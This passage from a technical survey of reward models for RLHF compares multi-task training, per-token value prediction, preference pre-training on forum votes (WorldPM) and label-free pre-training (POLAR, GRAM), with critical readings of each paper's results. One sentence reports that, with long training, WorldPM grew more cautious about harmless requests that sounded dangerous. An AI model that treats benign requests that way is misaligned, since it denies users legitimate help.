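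An 8-billion-parameter SMORM with learned weights reached 90.4 on RewardBench, level with ArmoRM, which had trained on far more rated responses (585,000 against 20,000). Two larger regression models trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 with 70 billion parameters and 92.0 with 340 billion. (The paper prints 93.7 for the largest, apparently because the entries in that row are one column out of place.)

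According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on multi-attribute reward models focused on making scores interpretable and steerable, and largely did not explore how robust the models are in policy training. They therefore trained Gemma policies with PPO and also ran best-of-N with up to 405 samples per prompt, then scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the harder test, the prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data. All the rated responses also appeared in the preference pairs, so SMORM was trained with extra labels but no extra text.

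SMORM's gold score kept rising under both PPO and best-of-N and ended well above those of the alternatives. One alternative averaged the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models. It did fairly well with PPO, but with best-of-N it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. SMORM's preference head alone did about as well as an average of all its heads, so the attribute ratings had improved the preference scores through the shared features, as multi-task training is meant to do. However, no people judged the policies.

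The paper's theoretical explanation for this is less convincing. It proves that a response's average attribute score is at least c · r − ε, where r is its preference score and c and ε are constants. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, a preference score of 2 guarantees only that the attribute average is at least 0. The proof also assumes that the hidden states are bounded. Under that assumption, a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two linear heads, even ones never trained together.

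### Keeping the ability to generate text

A reward model's scalar head starts with random weights, and early in training the gradients that pass through it can distort features that the network learned in pre-training. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original language-modelling layer beside the new head and train both:

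loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

They call the result the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It needs no new data, because the text-generation loss uses the responses in the preference pairs. They tried three versions of that loss: DPO, DPO without a reference model, and an imitation loss on the chosen response,

−log σ( β · log π(chosen) )

The imitation loss looks unusual, but a whole response has a very low probability, so it behaves almost like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If log π is −100 and β is 0.1, the loss is 10.00005, practically the same as −β · log π. This simplest version was also the most reliable, and with 40,000 training pairs it was the most accurate of the three on every test set in the table below. (ChARM's small language-modelling loss for role-playing has the same purpose, and preference-model pre-training can include one too.)

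The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. The other two test sets have different kinds of prompts and responses.

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 pairs, plain loss | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 pairs, GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 pairs, plain loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
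| 40,000 pairs, GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

GRM helped most outside the training distribution and, usually, when training data were scarce. Freezing the network also protects its features, but it gave only 63.8% on Unified-Feedback with the larger dataset, so the features have to adapt. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, GRM with a linear head raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 78.3, while a margin loss lowered it to 62.8. An 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model built from the same starting model and training data.

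Yang and colleagues then tested whether the gain also led to better policies. They followed the method of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 20,000 pairs. Under best-of-N with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the plain model. With some of the alternatives, the gold score levelled off or declined beyond a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples per prompt. Under PPO, the gold score began to fall early with the other reward models, while with GRM it rose along with the reward model's own score. GRM also still performed well after they flipped a quarter of the training labels.

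Zhang and colleagues got less favourable results from a similar set-up with the same gold model. In their PPO runs on familiar prompts, GRM's gold score rose quickly and then fell. The gold score also fell under best-of-N with a 2-billion-parameter GRM trained on a different dataset. They suggest that reward modelling and text generation change the shared features in conflicting ways, which makes GRM sensitive to α. GRM was competing with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. The two papers show that the text-generation loss can improve a policy, but not that it reliably prevents overoptimisation.

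### Predicting the final score at every token

A reward model computes a hidden state at every token, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the last one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) also trains the same scalar head to predict the final score from every earlier token. This method, called temporally coherent reward modelling, needs no new labels.

It adds two squared-error terms for each response. With r_k as the score at token k and r_K as the final score, they are

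lookahead = Σ ( r_k − r_K )²

smoothness = Σ ( r_k − r_(k+1) )²

with weights of 0.01 and 0.1. For a three-token response with scores of 0.5, 1 and 2, the lookahead term is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 and the smoothness term is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Together they add 0.16 to the loss. Training treats the later score in each difference as a constant. Otherwise the model could also shrink these terms by pulling the final score towards the poor early guesses, and in Nikulkov's tests accuracy on full responses then dropped sooner as the lookahead weight rose.

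Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome. If responses that start the same way end with a score of 2 half the time and 0 the other half, the best early prediction is 1. PPO's value function makes the same kind of prediction, and the two extra terms have the same form as standard losses for training a value function.

Nikulkov trained models of several sizes on 90% of a public preference dataset and tested them on the rest, using either whole responses or only the first half of each.

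| Starting model | Whole response, plain loss | Whole response, with extra terms | First half, plain loss | First half, with extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

The extra terms made scores for partial responses far more informative without changing accuracy on complete ones. For a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number, whereas the plain model's scores were mostly noise. However, too much smoothing reduces accuracy on complete responses, which fell to 87.3% for Llama with the smoothness term alone at a weight of 10.

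Early scores are predictions of how a response will end, not judgements of the text so far, and are based on the assumption that it will continue like the training data. A policy's responses drift away from that data during reinforcement learning, but the scores were still good enough to replace PPO's separate value function. Using one frozen network as both reward model and value function reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while the policy's scores on validation prompts stayed about the same.

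Policy training needed less computation, but the policy itself did not improve. In a test of a variant that trains a small adapter for the value function, a language model judged the new policy better in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy better in 34.3% (p = 0.85).

### Preferences as the second task in robotics

Robotics researchers have also tested multi-task reward models on policies, with the roles of the tasks reversed. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to estimate from video how much of a task a robot has completed. For a successful attempt, the target at frame t of T is t/T. Failed attempts have no such natural labels, because a robot may make progress and then undo it.

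Preferences make failed attempts usable, since a success is clearly better than a failure at the same task. The loss sums three equally weighted terms, for predicting progress, whether the task is finished, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The preference head processes both videos together, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately. Replacing this head with a Bradley–Terry loss made the model worse at ranking attempts from scenes it had not seen, lowering the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.33.

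Liang and colleagues also varied the loss weights on simulated tasks. The rank correlation on unseen tasks was 0.92 with equal weights for preference and progress, 0.90 with double weight on preference, and 0.88 with double weight on progress. They measured only reward quality in this sweep.

For policies, they compared reward models trained on different objectives. Adding the preference loss to progress prediction raised the rank correlation on unseen simulated tasks from 0.63 to 0.74. It also made the progress estimates for successful attempts slightly less accurate, lowering their correlation with time from 0.96 to 0.90. Adding 1,929 failed attempts to the 1,709 successful ones raised the rank correlation to 0.92 and the correlation with time to 0.98.

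They then trained policies from scratch on two of these tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five runs per reward model. Policies learned fastest with the full reward model, two to four times as fast as with a reward given only for success. Unlike the progress-only model, the full model was trained on failed attempts as well as with the preference loss, so its lead doesn't isolate the effect of the second task. The two changes are hard to separate in practice because the model can't learn from most failures without the preference loss.

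## Pre-training on votes and other public preferences

A reward model can also be trained on a second task before the human preference data instead of alongside it. Collecting human comparisons is expensive, so a team often has only thousands of them, but public websites contain millions of votes and edits that also show which of two texts people preferred. In preference-model pre-training (PMP), which Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers first train the reward model on these public preferences and then fine-tune it on the smaller set of collected comparisons.

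### Imitation against preference modelling

For imitation learning, the researchers fine-tune a language model to reproduce only the better response in each pair. The resulting model can still rank two responses by the average log-probability it gives their tokens, so a response averaging −1.2 ranks above one averaging −1.5. Averaging keeps long responses from ranking lower merely because they contain more tokens.

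Askell and colleagues compared this with preference modelling with the Bradley–Terry loss on nine tasks, using models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Three tasks involve degrees of quality: choosing the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of a scene (the HellaSwag benchmark), and the more pleasant of two situations. The other six have right and wrong answers, such as whether a Python function passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable.

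Preference modelling was much more accurate on the three ranked tasks, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On the six binary tasks, the two methods did about equally well.

For the coding task, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, had language models write new versions, and ran the tests on each version. They trained the preference models on pairs of one passing and one failing version, and the imitation models on passing versions only. Each model then ranked 100 new attempts at each function in the test set. The top-ranked attempt passed about as often with either method.

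Imitation learning can use every correct answer as an example when answers are simply right or wrong, but when quality varies by degrees, it must either use only the very best examples, which are few, or also learn from mediocre ones. The binary result may not be general. The code models had already seen millions of Python files, which made imitation unusually strong, and Askell and colleagues note that contemporary work on mathematics problems, with only thousands of training examples, had found that a trained verifier worked better. Helpfulness is a matter of degree, so the ranked results are more relevant to RLHF.

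### Turning votes and edits into pairs

The pre-training pairs came from three public sources.

| Source | Better text in each pair | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | The answer with the higher score, based on votes | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes, where everything before it is the same | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | A section of a page after an editor has undone suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

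For Stack Exchange, the score of an answer is

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote total score −1. An answer with 3 upvotes therefore scores 2, or 3 if the asker accepted it, and one with 15 upvotes scores 4. Only answers with different scores can form a pair. Answers with 12 and 15 upvotes both score 4, so they can't, but a single upvote is enough to separate two unpopular answers.

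The researchers used Reddit data only from forums they considered high quality. They left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's behaviour, because it overlapped with one of their test sets. They used only the sections of Wikipedia pages that an edit had changed, which kept the texts short.

Training then has three stages:

1. Pre-train a language model on ordinary text (400 billion tokens in this case).
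2. Train it for one pass on the public pairs, with a learning rate a tenth as large.
3. Fine-tune it on the human preference pairs, with a learning rate a hundredth of the original.

Askell and colleagues tested PMP on summaries, HellaSwag and five sets of moral judgements, most of which are very different from Stack Exchange answers. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP on the combined data clearly improved average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less.

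These tests measured only accuracy. Bai and colleagues later used PMP for all the preference models behind Anthropic's early assistant. The policies trained with those models improved a great deal, but because every model used PMP, the improvement doesn't show how much PMP contributed.

### Good and bad labels instead of rankings

PMP worked better when the researchers did not train on the rankings directly. If answer A had beaten answer B, they replaced that pair with two new ones:

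- A with the label "good" should score higher than A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" should score higher than B with the label "good".

This step, called binarisation, doubles the number of pairs. Both sides of each new pair contain the same text, so the loss never compares A with B. Adding a constant to both of A's scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The model has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but it doesn't have to put all answers on a single scale.

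Binarisation raised average test accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and about 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000, although the effect varied a lot between test sets. This surprised some of the researchers, because preference modelling had shown its largest advantage on ranked data. They suggest that a model pre-trained on rankings learns a detailed order, which it must first unlearn if it conflicts with the order in the fine-tuning data.

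They tested this explanation with artificial data. They put the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ in a random order of preference and fine-tuned models to predict which of two items came earlier. Before fine-tuning, they pre-trained separate models on versions of the order in which they had swapped 10, 40, 160 or 640 randomly chosen pairs of items. Ten swaps move about 3% of the items, and 640 move about 85%. They pre-trained another model on good and bad labels, with the first half of the original order labelled good.

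The model needed more fine-tuning data when the pre-training order was more scrambled. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pre-training was worse than no pre-training. Pre-training on good and bad labels worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled order.

The experiment shows that pre-training on a conflicting order can do harm. It is weaker evidence for binarisation, because the good and bad labels came from the correct order, whereas in practice a team binarises votes that may conflict with its own annotators' preferences. A more realistic test would have been to binarise the scrambled orders too and check whether the harm disappeared.

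### Adding an imitation loss

The other finding concerned the loss used during PMP. Askell and colleagues added an imitation loss on the better text in each pair:

loss = λ · preference loss + μ · imitation loss

with both weights set to 1. To find out which part mattered, they compared four ways of preparing a model for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning stage was the same in each case. The main comparison used Reddit pairs for PMP, with summaries and HellaSwag as the tests.

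| Loss during PMP | λ | μ | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PMP | – | – | Baseline |
| Preference loss only | 1 | 0 | Better with very little fine-tuning data, worse with more |
| Imitation loss only | 0 | 1 | About the same as the baseline |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Consistently better |

The same pattern appeared with the other datasets. The imitation-only version is a useful control because it shows that training on more forum text was not enough to produce the gain.

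The proposed reason is that the preference loss alone lets the model rely on superficial features, such as length or the frequency of certain words, that predict votes but don't carry over to other kinds of text. Predicting every word of the better text forces the network to keep more useful features of language. The text-generation loss that Yang and colleagues add during fine-tuning has a similar purpose. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not examine which features the models had learned.

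With binarised pairs, the "better" text is the one with the correct label. The imitation loss therefore trains the model to predict both the better answers, marked as good, and the worse answers, marked as bad.

Another smaller change that helped was to put a special marker at the end of every text and read the score there. Without the marker, the input doesn't show whether the text is finished, and one or two more words can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

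They also tried a version of PMP that needs fewer votes. They kept the better comment from each Reddit pair and replaced the worse one with a comment written by a language model. These pairs led to significantly better accuracy on HellaSwag than pairs of human-written comments did, and somewhat better accuracy on summaries, with mixed results on moral judgements. HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries came from language models, so part of the gain could have come from the reward model learning to recognise machine-written text.

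### Scaling up to 15 million pairs

Askell and colleagues mainly studied how PMP reduces the need for fine-tuning data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of much larger-scale pre-training. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange.

To choose the source, they first trained three 7-billion-parameter models, each on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit or Quora. On RewardBench, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. It also did best on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 62.8%, compared with 55.1% for Reddit and 60.2% for Quora. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well as one trained on all the sites (83.3 on RewardBench and 62.9% on the Chatbot Arena votes), so what people value in a mathematics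 answer seems to carry over to many other subjects.

The researchers labelled the answer with the higher net vote as chosen, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra vote. They also tested whether larger vote differences gave better training data. A model trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more votes scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on pairs that differed by one or two (85.2 against 79.9), but lower on RM-Bench (71.1 against 75.2). The vote difference may therefore not be a reliable measure of preference strength, probably in part because popular questions attract more votes of every kind.

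Forum votes look noisy, so the researchers tried removing every pair on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange. They decided against filtering because they thought it would teach the new model the old model's preferences. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Stack Exchange, where filtering gained little, but the Quora result suggests that many Quora users voted for something other than quality.

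Wang and colleagues write that they follow the binary approach of 2021, but the procedure they describe uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss on chosen and rejected answers, with no good and bad labels and no imitation loss. PMP can evidently work without either, at least with more data and stronger starting models. Without a direct comparison, we cannot tell whether adding them would have improved WorldPM.

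### What improved with scale

The researchers tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on test sets of three kinds as training went on.

| Kind of test | Examples | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Well-written responses that contain a factual error or miss the point | Loss fell for models of every size |
| Objective | Mathematics, code, factual questions and checkable instructions | Loss fell on every test for the 72-billion-parameter model, on a few for the 7-billion one and on none for the 1.5-billion one |
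| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, trained annotators' ratings and GPT-4's judgements | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

The loss fell roughly as a power law on adversarial tests, and on objective tests with the largest model, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by a similar proportion. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss rose on some of the harder coding and science questions. On safety tests, the models became good at recognising harmful responses, but with long training they also became more cautious about harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

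The adversarial tests used fixed responses, so the results don't show that a policy in training would stop finding polished but wrong answers that score well.

Style partly explains the results on the subjective tests. Many people and language-model judges favour long, heavily formatted responses. Early in training, WorldPM favoured them even more strongly than the forum voters did. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, it was soon right 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. Accuracy then rose steadily on the pairs won by the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. The model was relying less on length, which lowers its score on a test set whose judges reward length.

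To measure this effect, the researchers added style to the prediction:

prediction = σ( α · Δ + β · Z )

where Δ is WorldPM's score gap and Z contains the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. They chose the weights α and β to fit each test set. For responses of 300 and 100 tokens, the length difference is (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5. Suppose WorldPM scores the longer response 0.3 lower, and both weights are 1. Its score alone gives the longer response a 43% chance of winning, but allowing for the judges' taste for length raises that to σ(−0.3 + 0.5) = 55%.

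Correcting for style made little difference on HelpSteer2, which has carefully checked human ratings. It made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's judgements, and the difference grew with training and model size. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on HelpSteer2 and the Chatbot Arena votes, but fell just short of it on GPT-4's judgements. More training data still didn't lower the loss.

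Style therefore explains some of the results for larger models, but not why extra data didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the judges also disagree about other qualities. Overconfidence could also raise the loss, but extra data still didn't help after the correction, which adjusts for overconfidence by rescaling the score gaps with α.

Best-of-N results were more encouraging. WorldPM checkpoints from different points in training each picked the best of 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy, and later checkpoints picked shorter responses. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value conciseness, results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the score depended strongly on length, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs.

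### How much pre-training helps after fine-tuning

A team would normally fine-tune WorldPM on its own preference data, so it is more useful to know whether WorldPM is a better starting point than an ordinary language model. Wang and colleagues compared the two using three public datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy WorldPM added, after correcting for style.

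| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters: average of 18 tests | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| – Code (RM-Bench) | +8.6 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| – Mathematics (PPE) | +7.2 | +5.4 | +3.7 |
| – Misleading responses (OffsetBias) | +6.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 7 billion parameters: average of 18 tests | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

For the larger model, the average benefit had almost disappeared by 800,000 pairs, although a gain in mathematics remained. The smaller model still gained more than a point. The three datasets also differ in quality and subject, so their size may not be the only reason for the decline. (The paper's headline gains of more than 5%, and in some cases more than 10%, are relative. For example, the rise in code accuracy from 60.75% to 69.30% counts as 14%.)

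The researchers also fine-tuned versions of the 72-billion-parameter model saved after training on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Much of the improvement had appeared by 5 million pairs. After that, accuracy on objective questions rose fairly consistently, while other results fluctuated.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter reward model, pre-trained without human preference labels, beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points in preference evaluation.

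### Effects on best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues then used each fine-tuned reward model to choose the best of 64 responses from a Qwen2.5 policy of the same size. Language models judged the chosen responses. Each cell shows the result without WorldPM, followed by the result with it.

| Reward model and fine-tuning pairs | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
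|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 7,000 pairs | 65.9 → 70.3 | 43.7 → 46.3 | 40.0 → 42.1 |
| 7 billion, 100,000 pairs | 67.9 → 72.1 | 46.2 → 46.4 | 44.5 → 46.1 |
| 7 billion, 800,000 pairs | 72.4 → 74.6 | 53.2 → 51.0 | 46.2 → 46.3 |
| 72 billion, 7,000 pairs | 88.5 → 89.7 | 60.3 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 55.5 |
| 72 billion, 100,000 pairs | 89.2 → 90.4 | 60.0 → 63.7 | 56.8 → 59.8 |
| 72 billion, 800,000 pairs | 90.4 → 90.8 | 65.5 → 66.3 | 57.0 → 55.6 |

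WorldPM improved 16 of the 18 results. On Arena-Hard, a reward model trained with WorldPM on 7,000 human pairs did better than one trained without it on 100,000 pairs from a different dataset, at both sizes.

Both declines occurred with the largest fine-tuning dataset, which had 800,000 human pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval but none after adjustment for length, so it had probably just chosen shorter responses. Length can't explain the 72-billion-parameter model's loss of 1.4 points, which appeared only after the adjustment. With this much human data, pre-training on votes no longer reliably improves best-of-N.

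The researchers fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one starting from WorldPM and the other from an ordinary language model. They used each to train QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

| Test of the policy | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| In-house: mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| In-house: coding | 56.6 | 64.5 |
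| In-house: open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| In-house: creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| In-house: instruction following | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

The policy trained with WorldPM did better on all eight tests. The paper describes the gains on in-house tests as 4% to 8%. That range fits coding, creative writing and instruction following, but scores rose by only 2.3 points in mathematics and 1.1 on open questions.

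This is better evidence than most reward model research offers, because the two reward models had the same size and human preference data, and the policies had the same starting point and training algorithm. Since GRPO ignores the overall scale of the scores, the gain must come from better rankings, more useful relative gaps between responses, or chance. The paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so chance is hard to rule out for the smallest gains.

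The comparison also lacks a control for the extra text. WorldPM was trained on 15 million additional pairs, or about 30 billion tokens, and the other reward model was trained on none of them. Training a third reward model to imitate the same Stack Exchange answers, as Askell and colleagues did in their smaller experiments, would show whether the preferences themselves improved the policy.

The largest gain was in coding, where automatic tests can often replace a reward model. The 4.6-point gain in creative writing is more informative for a team deciding whether to adopt the method, because it suggests that pre-training on votes can improve a policy even on subjective tasks, where WorldPM's test loss did not fall with more data.

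## Pre-training without human preference labels

Forum votes still record people's judgements. A reward model can also train on pairs that nobody has compared, if researchers build each pair in a way that determines which response is labelled as chosen.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, pre-train reward models on mathematical web text. They cut passages in two, treat the true continuation as the chosen response, and use the continuations of other passages in the batch as rejected ones. Training on 11 million tokens raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points over the same network with an untrained scalar head. That figure comes from the best point in the run, so it slightly overstates the gain. When they cut only between sentences, the gain shrank to 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that this rule filled the batches with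 passages from unrelated pages, which are easy to reject and so teach the model less.

### Telling policies apart

Dou and colleagues build their pairs from the identity of the model that wrote each response. Their method, policy discriminative learning (POLAR), works as follows:

1. Take the opening of a document, up to 1,024 tokens long.
2. Pick two different language models at random from a large pool.
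3. Have the first model write two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second model write one, B.
4. Train the reward model to score A₂ as closer to A₁ than B is.

The loss has the Bradley–Terry form:

loss = −log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B) )

The network reads the prompt x, a reference response and a candidate response together, and its scalar head returns one number.

The pool held 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints from the training of one further model. They produced 3.6 trillion tokens, of which 99% were continuations of ordinary text and 1% were answers to instructions. Although the method reduces the need for annotators, it still requires a lot of computation, and pre-training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 GPUs for 175 hours.

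Dou and colleagues derive the idea from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, π* ∝ π_init · exp(r/β), where π_init is the starting policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_init(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Any target policy therefore defines a reward, which is high for responses that the target produces more often than the starting policy does. Averaged over the target's responses, the first term equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies. The researchers conclude that a reward model can measure how far the current policy is from a target, with one sampled response standing in for each.

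The derivation motivates the method, but the loss doesn't follow from it. The formula scores one response using the probabilities of two known policies, whereas POLAR scores the similarity of two texts. The sign also changes, because the divergence grows as policies move apart, while POLAR's score falls.

What the loss teaches can be worked out directly. With a large pool and a network flexible enough to learn any score, the loss is lowest when

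r(x, reference, y) = log( P(y | x, reference) / P(y | x) ) + constant

P(y | x) is the average probability of y across the pool. P(y | x, reference) is the same average with more weight on models that are likely to have written the reference. If conditioning on the reference makes a candidate three times as probable, its score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above the constant, whatever its quality.

Quality enters in the fine-tuning stage, which does use human labels. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response becomes the reference, and the loss is

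loss = −log σ( r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, worst) )

Before fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter version of POLAR matched human preferences 66.3% of the time. An OpenAI text-embedding model, which only measures how similar the candidate is to the reference, matched them 65.5% of the time. Fine-tuning raised POLAR's accuracy to 74.0%.

### What the reference answer contributes

POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt, even when it is used after training. For reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues took reference answers for 1.25 million prompts from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The policy gets a higher reward when its answer resembles the stronger model's, so the reward partly measures imitation.

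In one POLAR example, the prompt is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer is one sentence long. The 7-billion-parameter model scored a reworded correct answer at −1.3, a correct answer that counted letter by letter at −6.5, and wrong answers at −9.5 or less. Both correct answers scored above the wrong ones, but the gap between them was wider than the gap between the letter-by-letter answer and the best wrong answer.

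The preference tests also give POLAR a reference, the top-ranked response to a question, and POLAR has to tell the second-ranked response from the third. On science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Dou and colleagues tested the existing models with and without the reference in the prompt and kept the better result, but those models had never been trained to use one.

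An ablation separates the effect of the reference from that of pre-training. All the reward models in the table trained on the same human rankings. The last column shows an InternLM3-8B policy's average score over 20 benchmarks after PPO. The policy scored 56.5 before PPO.

| Reward model | All preference tests | Science and technology | Creative writing | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion, no reference | 63.3% | 59.5% | 57.9% | 57.6 |
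| 1.8 billion, reference | 72.6% | 75.0% | 81.6% | 59.5 |
| 1.8 billion, reference and pre-training | 74.0% | 79.8% | 85.5% | 62.6 |
| 7 billion, no reference | 70.8% | 54.8% | 65.8% | 59.7 |
| 7 billion, reference | 76.5% | 77.4% | 86.8% | 60.8 |
| 7 billion, reference and pre-training | 76.3% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 63.2 |

Most of the improvement in preference accuracy came from the reference. At 7 billion parameters, pre-training left average accuracy about the same but raised the policy's score by 2.4 points, more than the reference did. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this benefit. At 1.8 billion parameters, pre-training raised the policy's score by about 3 points. The ablation doesn't show that learning to tell policies apart caused these gains, because it had no control model trained on the same 3.6 trillion tokens with an ordinary language-modelling loss.

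The gains from PPO held across four policies. WorldPM, the 72-billion-parameter model pre-trained on forum votes, was the strongest of the existing reward models that Dou and colleagues tested.

| Policy | Before PPO | WorldPM | POLAR, 1.8 billion | POLAR, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
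| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

These figures average several runs, but POLAR had answers from stronger models to compare against and WorldPM did not, so the two methods differ in the information available to them as well as in training. Nearly 60% of Llama's gain came from three automated tests of open-ended answers. On one of them, AlpacaEval, its score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. The judges in such tests may favour answers that resemble those of the models that wrote the references. Llama's average on mathematics rose less, from 67.6 to 72.2, and its score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 60.7 to 50.7.

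Supervised fine-tuning on the references did not give the same gains. Qwen2.5 32B averaged 65.8, and InternLM3 stayed at 56.4. Dou and colleagues tried the embedding model's similarity score only on the preference tests. A further control would be to use that score as the reward in PPO.

They also fitted scaling laws to five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

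L is the validation loss, N the number of parameters and C the training compute. Both curves fit closely (R² is about 0.99), but they are shallow, and a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by only 9%. The loss measures how well the model tells policies apart. Since pre-training changed accuracy and policy scores so differently at 7 billion parameters, the fits can't be used to predict either.

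### Learning to write both responses

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, pre-train a generative reward model on pairs of responses without using the preference labels. The model learns to write both responses to a prompt:

loss = −log π( response 1, response 2 | prompt )

This stage treats good and bad responses the same, so it can teach the model what responses look like and how they vary, but not which ones people prefer. In a second stage, the model learns from labelled pairs to read a prompt and two responses and answer "A" or "B" for the preferred one.

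The second stage uses label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues show to be a regularised ranking loss. Let d be the model's logit for the correct letter minus its logit for the other letter. If only these two answers are possible, the correct one has probability σ(d), and smoothing by ε gives

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(d) − ε · log σ(−d)

Since log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(d) + ε · d

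The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises wide gaps. With ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.41 at d = 1, 0.33 at d = 2.2 and 0.42 at d = 4. The minimum at 2.2 is the same limit that smoothing puts on a scalar reward model.

The algebra holds for any choice between two options, so it links the losses of generative and scalar reward models, but the models are not equivalent. A scalar model scores each response separately and subtracts the scores to get d, so its preferences always follow a consistent order. A generative model computes d from both responses together, so it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

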